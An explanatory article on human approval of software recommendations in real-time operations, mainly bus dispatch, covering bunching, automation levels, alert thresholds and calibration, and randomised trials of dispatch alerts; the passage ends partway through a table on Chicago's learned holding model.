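# Human approval of AI recommendations in real-time operations, with public transit dispatch as the main example

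## What an approval gate is and where it sits in a transit control room

An approval gate is a point in a process where a proposed action cannot take effect until an authorised person accepts it. Staff in a transit control centre monitor a network's buses, trams or trains and intervene when the service departs from its plan. They have traditionally spotted problems and chosen remedies themselves, working mostly by radio and telephone. Some centres now also have software that uses live vehicle positions to predict problems several minutes ahead and propose specific remedies, such as holding one bus at a stop for two minutes. The approval gate comes after the proposal, when a person accepts, changes or rejects it.

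### One late bus, six steps

Suppose buses A, B and C run in that order on a route, scheduled eight minutes apart. The time between one bus and the next at the same point is called the headway. Heavy boarding and a run of red lights make B four minutes late, so the gap between A and B grows to twelve minutes and the gap between B and C shrinks to four. More riders than usual gather during the longer gap, so B spends more time at each stop and falls further behind. C has fewer riders to pick up, so it runs faster. If nobody intervenes, C catches B and the two travel as a pair behind a long gap, which transit staff call bunching.

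Software in the control centre compares the positions of the buses with the timetable and with each other, and detects that B is late. It predicts that C will catch B before the end of the route and proposes holding C, which means keeping it at a stop or terminal for a set time to even out the headways. A hold of two minutes would leave six minutes in front of C and six behind it. C is less than two minutes from the stop where it would wait, so the controller has that long to approve or reject the hold. If she approves, somebody has to tell the driver, and the driver has to wait. Finally, a person or a system has to record what the software proposed, what the controller decided and what the bus did.

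Control centres went through six steps long before they had software to help: detect, predict, propose, approve, carry out and record. The middle steps mostly happened in one person's head. Software changes who does each step and how much of the process leaves a record.

### The people at each step

A controller watches the service from the control centre and approves or rejects actions. For *Dynamics and Processes in Operations Control Centers in Urban Public Transport*, Bachmann, Briem and colleagues visited bus and tram control centres in five cities in Germany and Singapore, where they interviewed directors and trainers and sat beside staff during rush hours. Teams of four to about 30 controllers (the paper calls them dispatchers) looked after fleets of about 150 to 3,000 vehicles. If the smallest team had the smallest fleet and the largest team the largest, each controller looked after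 roughly 40 to 100 vehicles. Some centres assign each controller fixed lines, while in others whoever is free takes the next call.

Much of the work consists of those calls. Drivers can send four kinds of signal, in descending order of priority: an assault, an accident, a relief driver who has not turned up, and a request to talk, which covers delays. When the proposal to hold bus C reaches the approval gate, the dispatcher who must decide may be listening to an assault over an open channel and calling the police, so the minute or two nominally allowed for the decision may not be available.

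The same study describes how controllers handle a late bus without a recommendation. A colour code on the screen marks each run as early, on time, slightly late or very late. The controller usually notices a delay before the driver reports it and calls the driver. If the delay is severe, the controller checks whether the next bus is catching up and, if so, how full the late bus is. A full bus carries on, and its driver calls again from a later stop. If the bus is nearly empty, the driver may have to let the passengers off to wait for the bus behind, then either run empty to the terminal or short-turn, which means ending the trip before its last stop so that the vehicle can start back on time. Controllers consider short-turning only when the next trip would otherwise start late, because it is hard on the passengers who have to get off. When every bus on a line is late, controllers stop following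 the timetable and try to preserve the headway.

Other people have information that the controller lacks. A field supervisor works at a terminal or a busy stop and gives drivers instructions in person. A garage clerk knows which drivers have not reported for work and which trips will therefore not run. A missing trip doubles the gap between buses even if no bus is late, and vehicle positions alone may not show why. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025) report in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* that in Chicago the garage usually passes this information to supervisors and controllers by voice, sometimes at short notice or not at all. Chicago's field supervisors also have no direct line to drivers, so they have to meet them at the stop. The driver makes the final decision about whether the bus waits. Compliance refers to whether drivers and other staff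 follow the approved instruction, and a system that logs only approvals will not record it.

Railways divide the work differently. In German rail control, the train dispatcher decides the order and routing of trains over a corridor or larger network, while the signal setter sets the signals in a compact local area and is responsible for safety there. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, note that the two usually talk by telephone, so every change of plan requires a call. On such a railway, a recommendation may need both of them to accept it, and Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, plans to require this for its own assistant.

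In the control centres that Bachmann and colleagues visited, the controller writes up each case once it is over, recording the driver, the line, the run, the situation and the measures taken. That is enough to reconstruct an incident, but an auditor of an approval gate would also need the proposals that controllers refused or never saw, which this kind of log does not include.

### Why uneven gaps lengthen waits

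Riders of a frequent service mostly turn up without checking a timetable. Their average wait then depends on the spread of the headways as well as on their mean. Rodriguez and colleagues use the standard formula:

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{H}{2}\left(1 + \left(\frac{s}{H}\right)^2\right)$$

where $H$ is the mean headway and $s$ its standard deviation. If the buses come at perfectly even intervals, $s$ is zero and the mean wait is half the headway. Any unevenness adds to it. The reason is that a rider who arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, simply because long gaps take up more of the hour. Most people therefore experience the bad gaps, and an agency that reports only its average headway will not see the problem.

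In this example, the three gaps between buses A, B, C and D always add up to 24 minutes, so $H$ stays at 8.

| Situation | Gaps (minutes) | $s$ (minutes) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| On plan | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 4 min 0 s |
| B four minutes late | 12, 4, 8 | 3.3 | 4 min 40 s |
| C held for two minutes | 12, 6, 6 | 2.8 | 4 min 30 s |
| C has caught B | 16, 0, 8 | 6.5 | 6 min 40 s |

The hold saves ten seconds per waiting rider but keeps everyone already aboard C sitting still for two minutes. The current gaps alone don't justify that delay. The hold is justified because it is meant to prevent the wait in the last row, which is two minutes longer than the present one. The controller is therefore approving a forecast that C will catch B. If that forecast is wrong, the software has proposed delaying C's riders for very little benefit.

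An agency that uses the formula to judge such a system is assuming that riders arrive at random and that everyone can board the first bus. The first assumption fails on a half-hourly route, where people plan around the timetable. When the bus behind a long gap is too full to take everyone waiting, the true wait is longer than the formula gives.

### Degrees of automation

Engineers have a common vocabulary for dividing a task between a person and a machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper also gives a ten-level scale for choosing an action, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person.

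| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the choice | Alert |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out the suggested action if the person approves | Action on approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a set time to veto, then acts | Action unless vetoed |
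| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | |

An alert warns that something is wrong or soon will be, without proposing an action. It sits at level 1 for the choice of action even when the analysis behind it is highly automated, which is why the four stages need separate ratings. The software that watches bus C gathers positions and makes its forecast with almost no human help, then proposes one action for a person to judge. It has no part in the last stage, because a driver has to keep the bus stopped. A single label for the whole system, such as "AI dispatching", would hide these differences.

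The difference between a recommendation and action on approval looks small on a bus route. At level 4, the controller reads the suggestion and then radios the driver. At level 5, the controller presses a button that sends the instruction to a display in the cab. A person holds the bus in both cases, but only level 5 is an approval gate in the strict sense, because the controller's acceptance triggers the action. At level 4, a controller can ignore a suggestion or follow half of it without the system registering anything. Some buttons look like approval gates but only record decisions that have already taken effect. In the Chicago bus pilots, for example, the supervisor pressed "confirm" after telling the driver to hold.

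Action on approval and action unless vetoed differ in what happens when the controller does not respond. For example, a controller may be busy with an assault call when the system proposes holding bus C for two minutes. Under action on approval, the proposal lapses and C drives on. With a veto window, a set time in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead by itself, C waits two minutes although nobody has looked at the case. Either outcome might be better on a given afternoon. But if an agency calls both arrangements "human approval", an auditor cannot tell from the term whether an action goes ahead when nobody responds, which is what the auditor most needs to know.

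Researchers dispute how far the scale can guide a design. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by their colleague Kaber, agree that models of this type may not describe how people behave in complex systems and often make predictions that don't match real operations. That is a good reason not to choose level 5 over level 6 based on the scale alone. The scale is still useful for stating what a system does, and a specification that gives a level for each of the four stages is much harder to misread than one that requires "a human in the loop".

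### What stops an unsafe instruction

A train dispatcher who approves a bad recommendation can delay many people, but in normal operation the approval cannot make two trains collide, because separate equipment blocks unsafe commands before they reach the track.

An interlocking links the signals in an area to its points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. It keeps a signal at stop until the points along the route are locked in the right position and no conflicting route is set. Modern installations also require the track ahead to be clear. If a dispatcher approves two trains over the same junction at the same moment, the signal setter can set the route for one, and the interlocking blocks the other. Automatic train protection guards against driver error. Track equipment sends signal or speed information to the train, and an onboard unit applies the brakes if the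 driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal. Simpler versions check the train at fixed locations, and more advanced ones supervise its speed continuously.

Neither system judges whether an approved action is a good one, so both would allow a plan that keeps a full commuter train waiting behind an empty freight train. The gate on a railway is therefore mainly a check on quality: whether the new order of trains will reduce delay, treat train companies fairly and suit conditions that the software has no data on. The exception is when signalling equipment fails. Staff can then authorise trains to pass a stop signal under written procedures, and safety depends on people following those procedures. Anyone who specifies an approval gate for a railway should decide whether the software continues to make recommendations during such a failure.

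Buses have no equivalent of a railway's interlocking and train protection. The driver has to keep the bus safe by watching the road and braking, with traffic lights and traffic law as support, and nothing outside the bus will stop it if the driver errs. This is one reason why holding is such a common remedy. Drivers can receive an instruction to wait while the bus is stationary, but an instruction to speed up or slow down would reach them while they are busy driving in traffic. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) gives similar reasons for choosing holding over speed control: drivers respond late, road conditions limit what they can do, and sudden changes of speed can conflict with traffic rules and make passengers uncomfortable. A mistaken hold delays the bus by minutes, but it can do more harm if it pushes a driver towards the legal limit on driving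 time. Only the controller or a limit in the software can catch this, because neither the bus nor the road has a device that does.

### How common such systems are

Nobody seems to have counted approval gates in transit control rooms, and the available figures measure something broader. In May, the American Public Transportation Association (APTA, 2026), the industry's trade body in the United States, reported on a survey of 32 member agencies. It found that 47 percent, or about 15 agencies, used artificial intelligence in operations or planned to, compared with 50 percent for back-office work. The 47 percent combines current and planned use, and "operations" covers far more than live control of the service. Among agencies that have already deployed AI, the most common uses are customer support and customer analytics. Of the examples APTA lists, the closest to dispatching is Prairie Hills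 Transit in South Dakota, which carries passengers who book their trips. Software there assigns vehicles and schedules drivers, which staff used to do with handwritten notes. APTA does not mention whether anyone approves the assignments.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only the transit authorities of Stockholm and Santiago have reported relying on real-time tools to control headways, and control decisions elsewhere remain largely manual and improvised. Bachmann and colleagues had also found that optimisation software played a minor role in control centres, though their fieldwork predates 2022.

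Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority, a large agency with money to spend, has put a set of AI dashboards into daily use at its bus control centre, Gulf News reported. The dashboards track buses that leave early, predict trip cancellations and help staff plan bus deployments when the metro fails. The agency says early departures have fallen by more than 68 percent, but the figure comes without a baseline period or a method, so the drop may be due as much to closer supervision of drivers as to prediction. Most of the functions are not approval gates, because they only gather and analyse information. The article does not describe a controller accepting or rejecting a specific proposed action.

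Control rooms outside urban transit have reached a similar point. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that people still make the decisions in railways, air traffic and power grids, with varying amounts of automated support. Power-grid staff have little support and still explore remedies by hand. One grid control room now has a tool, GridOptions, that sets out the evidence for and against several options, so it sits at level 2 or 3 of the scale, not level 4.

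Agencies also differ in how they judge the risk of what they buy. *Measuring and Mitigating Risk in Transit Automation Testing and Implementation*, a project description from the US Transportation Research Board, lists false alarms, missed events and system testing among the areas where practice varies widely. Two agencies could use the same software with the same approval gate but hold the software to quite different standards.

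The most ambitious control-room assistant is still only a plan. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has won $2.1 million from Google for a three-year project, the Public Transit Intelligence Hub. Mass Transit's *MIT Transit Lab to develop AI hub for public transportation agencies* describes a platform that will combine an agency's separate monitoring, control and passenger-information systems. Control-centre staff will see the output of predictive models, optimisation software and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in a single interface. The project's technical lead, Awad Abdelhalim, says that "our goal isn't to automate those decisions", and the plan leaves them to transit staff. Jinhua Zhao, who leads the project with him and also co-wrote the Chicago study, expects the institutional side to be harder than the technology and counts staff's trust as part of the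 test. The plan does not settle whether staff will choose among options, approve single actions or only receive better information.

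## Turning live data into a warning with a likely outcome

Software compares live data, such as the position of bus B at 8:14, with an expected value based on the timetable, the planned headway or the time buses usually need for that stretch at that hour. Looking for large differences between the two is called anomaly detection, and on its own it can only reveal trouble that already exists. To warn earlier, the software has to forecast, for example, where buses B and C will be in ten minutes if B keeps losing time at each stop and C keeps gaining. It sends an alert when the forecast crosses a threshold, which somebody at the agency or the supplier has to choose.

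### Fixed rules and learned forecasts

The simplest warning is a fixed rule, such as "alert when a bus is five minutes late". Anyone can check it, and it needs no training data. But it measures only lateness, not the gaps between buses. When bus B runs four minutes late, the rule produces no alert, even though the bus is twelve minutes behind the one ahead. If every bus on the route runs six minutes late, the controller gets an alert for each one, even though the buses are evenly spaced.

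The five-minute threshold also has to suit the city. *Real-Time Bus Departure Prediction Using Neural Networks* (2025) found that Boston buses deviated from the timetable by nearly four minutes on average, so a five-minute rule there would probably trigger warnings for many ordinary trips.

A learned forecast instead gives the probability of a specific event, such as a 70 percent chance of a gap over 15 minutes at this stop within 20 minutes. Developers produce it by fitting a model to past records that pair what the system could observe at each moment with what happened afterwards. Because the forecast specifies an event, a place, a time limit and a probability, staff can later check it against a log.

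*On the tradeoff between sensitivity and specificity in bus bunching prediction* (2021) takes this approach with GPS data from buses. Instead of forecasting an exact headway, it uses logistic regression, a standard method that turns several measurements into one probability. The agency can then decide how high that probability must be before it alerts a controller. *Stop level bus clustering prediction* uses open data on vehicle positions, timetables and weather to forecast bunching at individual stops on a route in West Yorkshire. However, a controller can no longer check the warning in her head, and the model will do badly when conditions stop resembling those in its records.

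### How error grows with lead time

*RIDE* (2026), a public benchmark built from Belgian passenger train data, compares seven forecasting methods on the same cases. It fits the learned models to records from 2023 and 2024 and tests all seven methods on records from 2025. Each test starts from a snapshot of the network, with about 210 trains running on average. The methods then predict every train's delay at its next 15 timetable points, or about 40 minutes ahead. The simplest method predicts that each train will keep its present delay.

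| Minutes ahead | Average error if the present delay continues (seconds) | Average error of the best learned model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 38 | 24 |
| 10–15 | 72 | 53 |
| 20–25 | 96 | 72 |
| 30–35 | 122 | 95 |
| 40–45 | 167 | 131 |

The last rows make the models look slightly worse than they are. A train that is losing time takes longer to reach its next 15 points, so the longest lead times include more of these trains.

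An average error of a minute or two doesn't show that a model is good enough for dispatching, because most trains in the data barely change their delay. When a delay changed by less than half a minute, the simple method beat every learned model. When a delay grew by more than ten minutes, it grew by 21 minutes on average, and the best model was still wrong by 16. Those are the cases in which a train dispatcher most wants a warning. Some of them may be impossible to forecast, since current data can't show that a door will jam in ten minutes. *RSTGCN* (2025), which forecasts delays at Indian stations hours ahead, also reports that every model it compared did poorly when delays jumped abruptly, and that error grew with lead time.

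*Real Time Headway Predictions in Urban Rail Systems* (Usama and Koutsopoulos, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts headways on Chicago's Blue Line, a metro line. The network uses the last 30 minutes of headways along the whole line and the planned headways at the terminals. For northbound trains, its error was 55 seconds at 15 minutes ahead, 72 at 30, 94 at 45 and 110 at 60. Southbound errors were slightly lower. These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight, so they can't be compared with the Belgian figures in the table, which are plain averages. The Chicago results come from 50 simulations of the afternoon peak, used because the real tracking data had quality problems. Errors in live service would probably be larger.

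Errors of this kind turn a forecast into a probability. Suppose the model forecasts a gap of 16 minutes and the agency wants to know about gaps over 15. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{gap} > 15) = \Phi\left(\frac{16 - 15}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With the Chicago error at 15 minutes ahead ($\sigma$ = 55 seconds, or 0.92 minutes), the probability is 86 percent. With the error at 60 minutes ahead ($\sigma$ = 110 seconds), the same 16-minute forecast gives only 71 percent. An agency that asks for 80 percent before it alerts anyone would get the later warning and not the earlier one.

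This is the tradeoff between early and certain warnings, which better software reduces but doesn't remove. If the system waits until C is sure to catch B, C may already have passed the last stop where a hold would help.

The bell curve is convenient here, but it can mislead when applied to real data. When errors follow a bell curve, the root-mean-square error is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. For the best Belgian model, the ratio is 2.6 (195 seconds against 74). Pooling short and long lead times explains part of the difference, but the ratio also fits a pattern of many small errors and a few very large ones. A supplier should therefore calculate the probabilities from the model's past errors at each lead time, not from a bell curve.

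### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a system makes 1,000 checks, and 20 of them come before a real problem. Its detector catches 90 percent of the 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980. The controller receives 18 true alerts and 49 false ones, so only about 27 percent of the alerts are right. In general,

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1 - b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate (how common real problems are, here 0.02), $s$ is the sensitivity (the share of real problems the detector catches, here 0.9) and $f$ is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags, here 0.05). Engineers call the result precision, and doctors call it positive predictive value. It is low in this example because there are 49 harmless cases for every real problem, and a small share of a large number is still a lot of alerts.

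With a decent detector, raising the threshold removes false alerts faster than true ones. The rates for the loose and strict settings below are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Problems caught | Harmless cases flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Problems missed | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 10% | 19 | 98 | 1 | 16% |
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
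| Strict | 70% | 1% | 14 | 9.8 | 6 | 59% |

The strict setting makes alerts more than twice as likely to be correct but triples the number of missed problems. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a needless alert. If $M$ is the harm from missing a problem that staff could have prevented and $F$ is the harm from a needless alert, the system should alert staff whenever the probability of a problem exceeds $F/(F+M)$. An agency that considers a miss four times as bad as a needless alert should therefore set its threshold at 20 percent.

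Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness. The detector in the example is right in 949 of its 1,000 checks, or about 95 percent, but software that never sent an alert would be right in 980. A buyer needs separate figures for misses and false alerts on the service in question, because the share of checks that precede a problem varies. If only 5 checks in 1,000 precede a problem on a quiet Sunday, the same detector's alerts are right about 8 percent of the time.

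The number of checks also affects the controller's workload. If a controller looks after 50 buses and the software checks each one once a minute, it runs 1,000 checks in 20 minutes. At the rates in the example, that would produce 67 alerts, or more than three a minute. Many of them would concern the same pair of buses, and the software should merge these. An auditor should ask for the number of alerts per controller per hour after merging, because that is the load the controller faces.

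### Checking that 70 percent means 70 percent

The cost rule above only works if the probabilities are right. A forecast is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities.

Anyone with the logs can check whether the forecast probabilities are accurate. The logs must include every forecast with its probability, even those too low to trigger an alert, and what happened afterwards. The auditor groups the forecasts into probability bands and compares the share that came true in each band with the share predicted. Of 200 forecasts at around 70 percent, about 140 should have come true, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 127 to 153. If only 90 came true, the model's probabilities are too high, and a controller who trusts a 70 percent forecast is acting on a probability closer to 45 percent. Repeated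 forecasts about the same two buses should count once, or the sample will look larger than it is.

*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026), which forecasts ambulance travel times as ranges, notes that a model can match its target at one confidence level and miss it at others. It also checks short and long trips separately, because long trips are harder to predict and a fixed safety margin does not suit every distance. A method that widened the ranges as uncertainty grew did better. Its ranges were meant to contain the actual travel time for 90 percent of trips, and they did so for between 88.9 and 91.6 percent in each of four distance groups. A transit agency could check its own forecasts separately by route, time of day and lead time.

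Developers often do not check how well a model is calibrated. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of them developed a prediction model, and none of those assessed its calibration.

Checking forecasts against outcomes is harder in a control room than in weather forecasting because controllers can change the outcome. If the system forecasts a 15-minute gap and the controller prevents it, a good alert looks like a false alarm in the log. The cleanest remedy is to test in shadow mode, running the system on live data without showing its output to controllers. Controllers will still intervene on their own initiative, so the log has to record their actions too.

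Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In the example with 20 problems in 1,000 checks, a model that output "2 percent" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but dispatchers couldn't use it to tell which checks were more likely to involve a problem.

### What an alert should contain

An alert has to let a busy person judge quickly whether to look further. To do that, it needs four pieces of information, shown here for the late bus B and the bus behind it.

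| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| What the system observed | B is 4 minutes late; C is 4 minutes behind it instead of 8 (positions at 8:14) |
| What it expects, and when | C catches B before the end of the route, within 20 minutes |
| How sure it is | 70 percent |
| What happens if nobody acts | A 16-minute gap in front of the pair; mean wait rises from 4 min 40 s to 6 min 40 s |

The observation lets the controller compare the alert with her own screen, and the time stamp shows how old the positions are. Without the last row, she can see that something is likely to happen but not whether it is worth an interruption. For example, two buses that will bunch one stop before the terminal may not need anyone's attention.

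That last row is also the hardest to fill, because it requires a forecast of service without intervention, and the historical records include many interventions. The Chicago model offers one way to make this forecast. It takes terminal headways as an input, so staff can run it with the planned departures and then with changed ones, and compare the predicted headways down the line.

### What false alarms do to people

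After enough false alarms, people respond late or not at all, even to correct alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The choice of threshold therefore depends on psychology as well as the consequences of each error, because each false alert may make the next true one less useful. If the system often misses problems, a controller has to keep scanning the screen herself, so it saves her little work. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, examined both the reliability of an aid and its threshold, using a drone simulator in which a person and an automatic detector looked for the same targets. A single reliability figure doesn't show whether an aid's errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, so two aids with the same figure can differ in this way.

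In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments to estimate the reliability below which people do worse with an aid than without one. The number usually quoted from their review is 0.70. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites the review, puts the threshold at around 0.75. It adds that people may go on depending on an aid below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. Staff will therefore not necessarily notice when an aid's reliability falls below that level.

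The larger problem is applying the number to a control room. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also expresses the threshold as a $d'$ of 1.35. $d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between a detector's average reading when there is a problem and its average reading when there is none. A $d'$ of 1.35 corresponds to 75 percent correct answers only if problems are as common as non-problems and the detector misses problems as often as it raises false alarms. The detector in the worked example has a $d'$ of about 2.9, far above the threshold, but 73 percent of its alerts are false.

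A tender that demands "75 percent reliability" could therefore mean that 75 percent of all checks must be correct, which software that never alerts would easily achieve. It could also mean that 75 percent of alerts must be correct, which is hard to achieve when detecting rare events. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, faced the same ambiguity when it sought an acceptable accuracy for software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. It reported in a technical note that the software's measured accuracy can be very high or very low, depending on the method of analysis.

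### The Copenhagen trial

Emergency call centres have gone further than transit in testing whether a good detector improves the decisions of the people it alerts. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which takes about 130,000 calls a year. Its dispatchers, mostly nurses, must recognise a cardiac arrest over the telephone and talk the caller through chest compressions. During each call, a machine-learning model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it, or follow it and immediately send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle.

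An earlier test gave good reason to expect a benefit. On recordings of all 108,607 calls from 2014, the model identified 84.1 percent of cardiac arrests, compared with the 72.5 percent that dispatchers had recognised, according to a summary by the resuscitation body ILCOR (2024).

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The model processed only about three quarters of the calls received, or 169,049, because the servers were too small for the load and had downtime. It flagged 5,847 calls, and 5,242 of them entered the trial. A random-number program showed the alert in 2,581 of these and withheld it in 2,661. Blomberg and colleagues then removed the false alerts and some other cases, such as calls where someone had already started resuscitation. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

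| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert withheld (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect on recognition between 1.6 percentage points worse and 6.8 points better, so the alert could be useless or moderately useful. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model again detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, 85.0 percent against 77.5 percent.

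Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not following the alerts, and write that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Judging from their data, the alert also seems to have had little room to help. Dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent of all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls, but that total includes arrests the model missed. Only calls the model flagged could enter the trial, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests in those calls without help. A perfect response to every alert would therefore have added at most 9.5 percentage points, and they had planned the size of the trial around a difference of ten.

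The alert also made little difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised the arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, on average, and those who did not see it took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared. In most calls, the dispatcher seems to have been about to recognise the arrest anyway.

Dispatchers had reasons to doubt the alert in the calls where it could have made a difference. Only 17.8 percent of the model's alerts were right, compared with 55.8 percent of the dispatchers' own suspicions. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool also did not explain how it reached its predictions. The trial did not vary the training, the explanation or the false-alarm rate, so it cannot show which mattered most.

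If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest. That may well be worthwhile for cardiac arrests, but a bus controller who ordered 28 pointless holds for each gap she prevented would be right to ignore the alerts.

The design would suit a transit agency. Withholding a random share of low-stakes alerts would show whether the alerts change anything. The withheld cases would also help with the calibration check, because they show what happens when nobody receives a warning.

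### Later trials

The Copenhagen calls are now seven or eight years old, so the detection figures don't show what current speech models could do. More recent trials have still found a gap between how accurate a model is and how much it changes decisions. The gap was widest in the MARS-ED trial, which tested a risk score for emergency department patients. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the score ranked patients at least as well as clinicians' intuition. Its AUROC was 0.84, meaning that when a patient who went on to have the bad outcome was paired with one who did not, the score ranked the first patient higher 84 percent of the time. But it changed the treatment plan of one patient in 644, and clinicians in a subgroup rated its added value as low.

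A Swedish trial had a better result with a tool that dispatchers activated themselves. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations where several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. With the mark, the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to be in the worst condition 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent without it and 55.7 percent expected from choosing at random.

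The evidence is limited. The p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that using different random numbers to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and some dispatchers may have repeated the randomisation when it assigned them to work without the tool. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. They found only one other randomised trial in emergency dispatch, the one in Copenhagen, and had "some concerns" about bias there too.

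The dispatchers' behaviour changed more clearly than the outcomes did. They chose the model's patient in 80.9 percent of cases when the mark was on screen and in 54.0 percent when it was not. The tool may have had an easier task than the Copenhagen alert because it worked more like a recommendation. It responded to a question the dispatcher had just asked, when she had to choose anyway, and it could not interrupt her needlessly.

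Spangler and colleagues also coloured the mark red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. The marked patient was the one in the worst condition in 78.5 percent of the red cases but only 67.4 percent of the orange ones. Yet dispatchers followed the orange marks almost as often as the red ones, 80.3 percent of the time compared with 81.7 percent. A transit agency that prints "70 percent" on its alerts should check in its logs whether controllers treat a 70 differently from a 95.

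## Turning a warning into a proposed action

Once the software forecasts that bus C will catch bus B, it must calculate how long C should wait. *Mitigating Bus Bunching with Reinforcement Learning Enhanced by Semantic Stop Embedding* (2026) describes three methods researchers have used for bus holding. A rule calculates the hold directly from the current gaps between buses. An optimisation program estimates how much different holds would inconvenience passengers and searches for the combination that inconveniences them least, which can take much more computing time as it looks further ahead. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error, does most of the computing in advance, so it can propose a hold quickly once the bus is on the road.

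The Chicago Transit Authority (CTA) tried a rule and a learned model together in two pilots, in 2022 and 2023. Rodriguez and colleagues, who both deployed and evaluated the system, believe this was the first use of reinforcement learning in live bus control. Field supervisors passed the recommendations to drivers, so the pilots also show what happens after a person accepts a recommendation.

### The even-headway rule

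The rule applies when a bus reaches a control stop, which is a stop where staff may hold it:

$$\text{hold} = \max\left(\frac{\text{predicted gap behind} - \text{gap ahead}}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose a bus arrives six minutes after the one in front, and the next bus should arrive ten minutes later. The rule proposes holding the bus for half the difference, two minutes, which leaves eight minutes on either side. If the gap ahead is the larger one, the formula gives a negative number and the rule proposes no hold. The late bus B, with twelve minutes ahead of it and four behind, therefore gets no instruction, and the rule can help its passengers only by holding C.

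The software can measure the gap ahead because the bus in front has already passed, but it needs a forecast for the gap behind, which it can take from the arrival times the agency publishes for passengers. If that forecast is off by two minutes, the hold is off by one minute. A bus missing from the data can cause a much larger error.

Each hold also changes the next calculation. Once C has waited two minutes, bus D is six minutes behind it instead of eight. If the bus after D is eight minutes behind it, the rule proposes a one-minute hold for D, so the correction spreads down the line through shorter and shorter holds.

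Rodriguez and colleagues point out that supervisors and drivers can easily judge whether a hold calculated in this way makes sense. But the rule takes no account of how many people are on the bus. Let $d$ be the difference between the two gaps, $h$ the hold, $L$ the number of people aboard, and $r$ the number of riders who arrive each minute at all the stops ahead. If the gaps stay the same for the rest of the route and everyone can board, the hold saves $r\,h\,(d-h)$ rider-minutes of waiting and costs $L\,h$ rider-minutes on the bus. The best hold is then

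$$h = \frac{1}{2}\left(d - \frac{L}{r}\right)$$

or zero if the result is negative. With an empty bus, this is the even-headway rule. In the example with six and ten minutes, $d$ is 4. If ten riders a minute arrive at the stops ahead and 20 people are on the bus, the best hold is one minute, and with 40 people aboard it is zero.

This calculation leaves out the bunching that a hold is meant to prevent. Counting that benefit would lengthen the hold again, by an amount that depends on traffic, passenger numbers and the buses behind. A formula covering all of these would be hard to write, so the Chicago team trained a model in a simulator instead.

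### The learned holding model

The model receives six inputs when a bus reaches a control stop:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Gap to the bus in front | Measured |
| Gap to the bus behind | Arrival prediction |
| Gap in front of the preceding bus | Measured |
| Position of the stop along the route | Route data |
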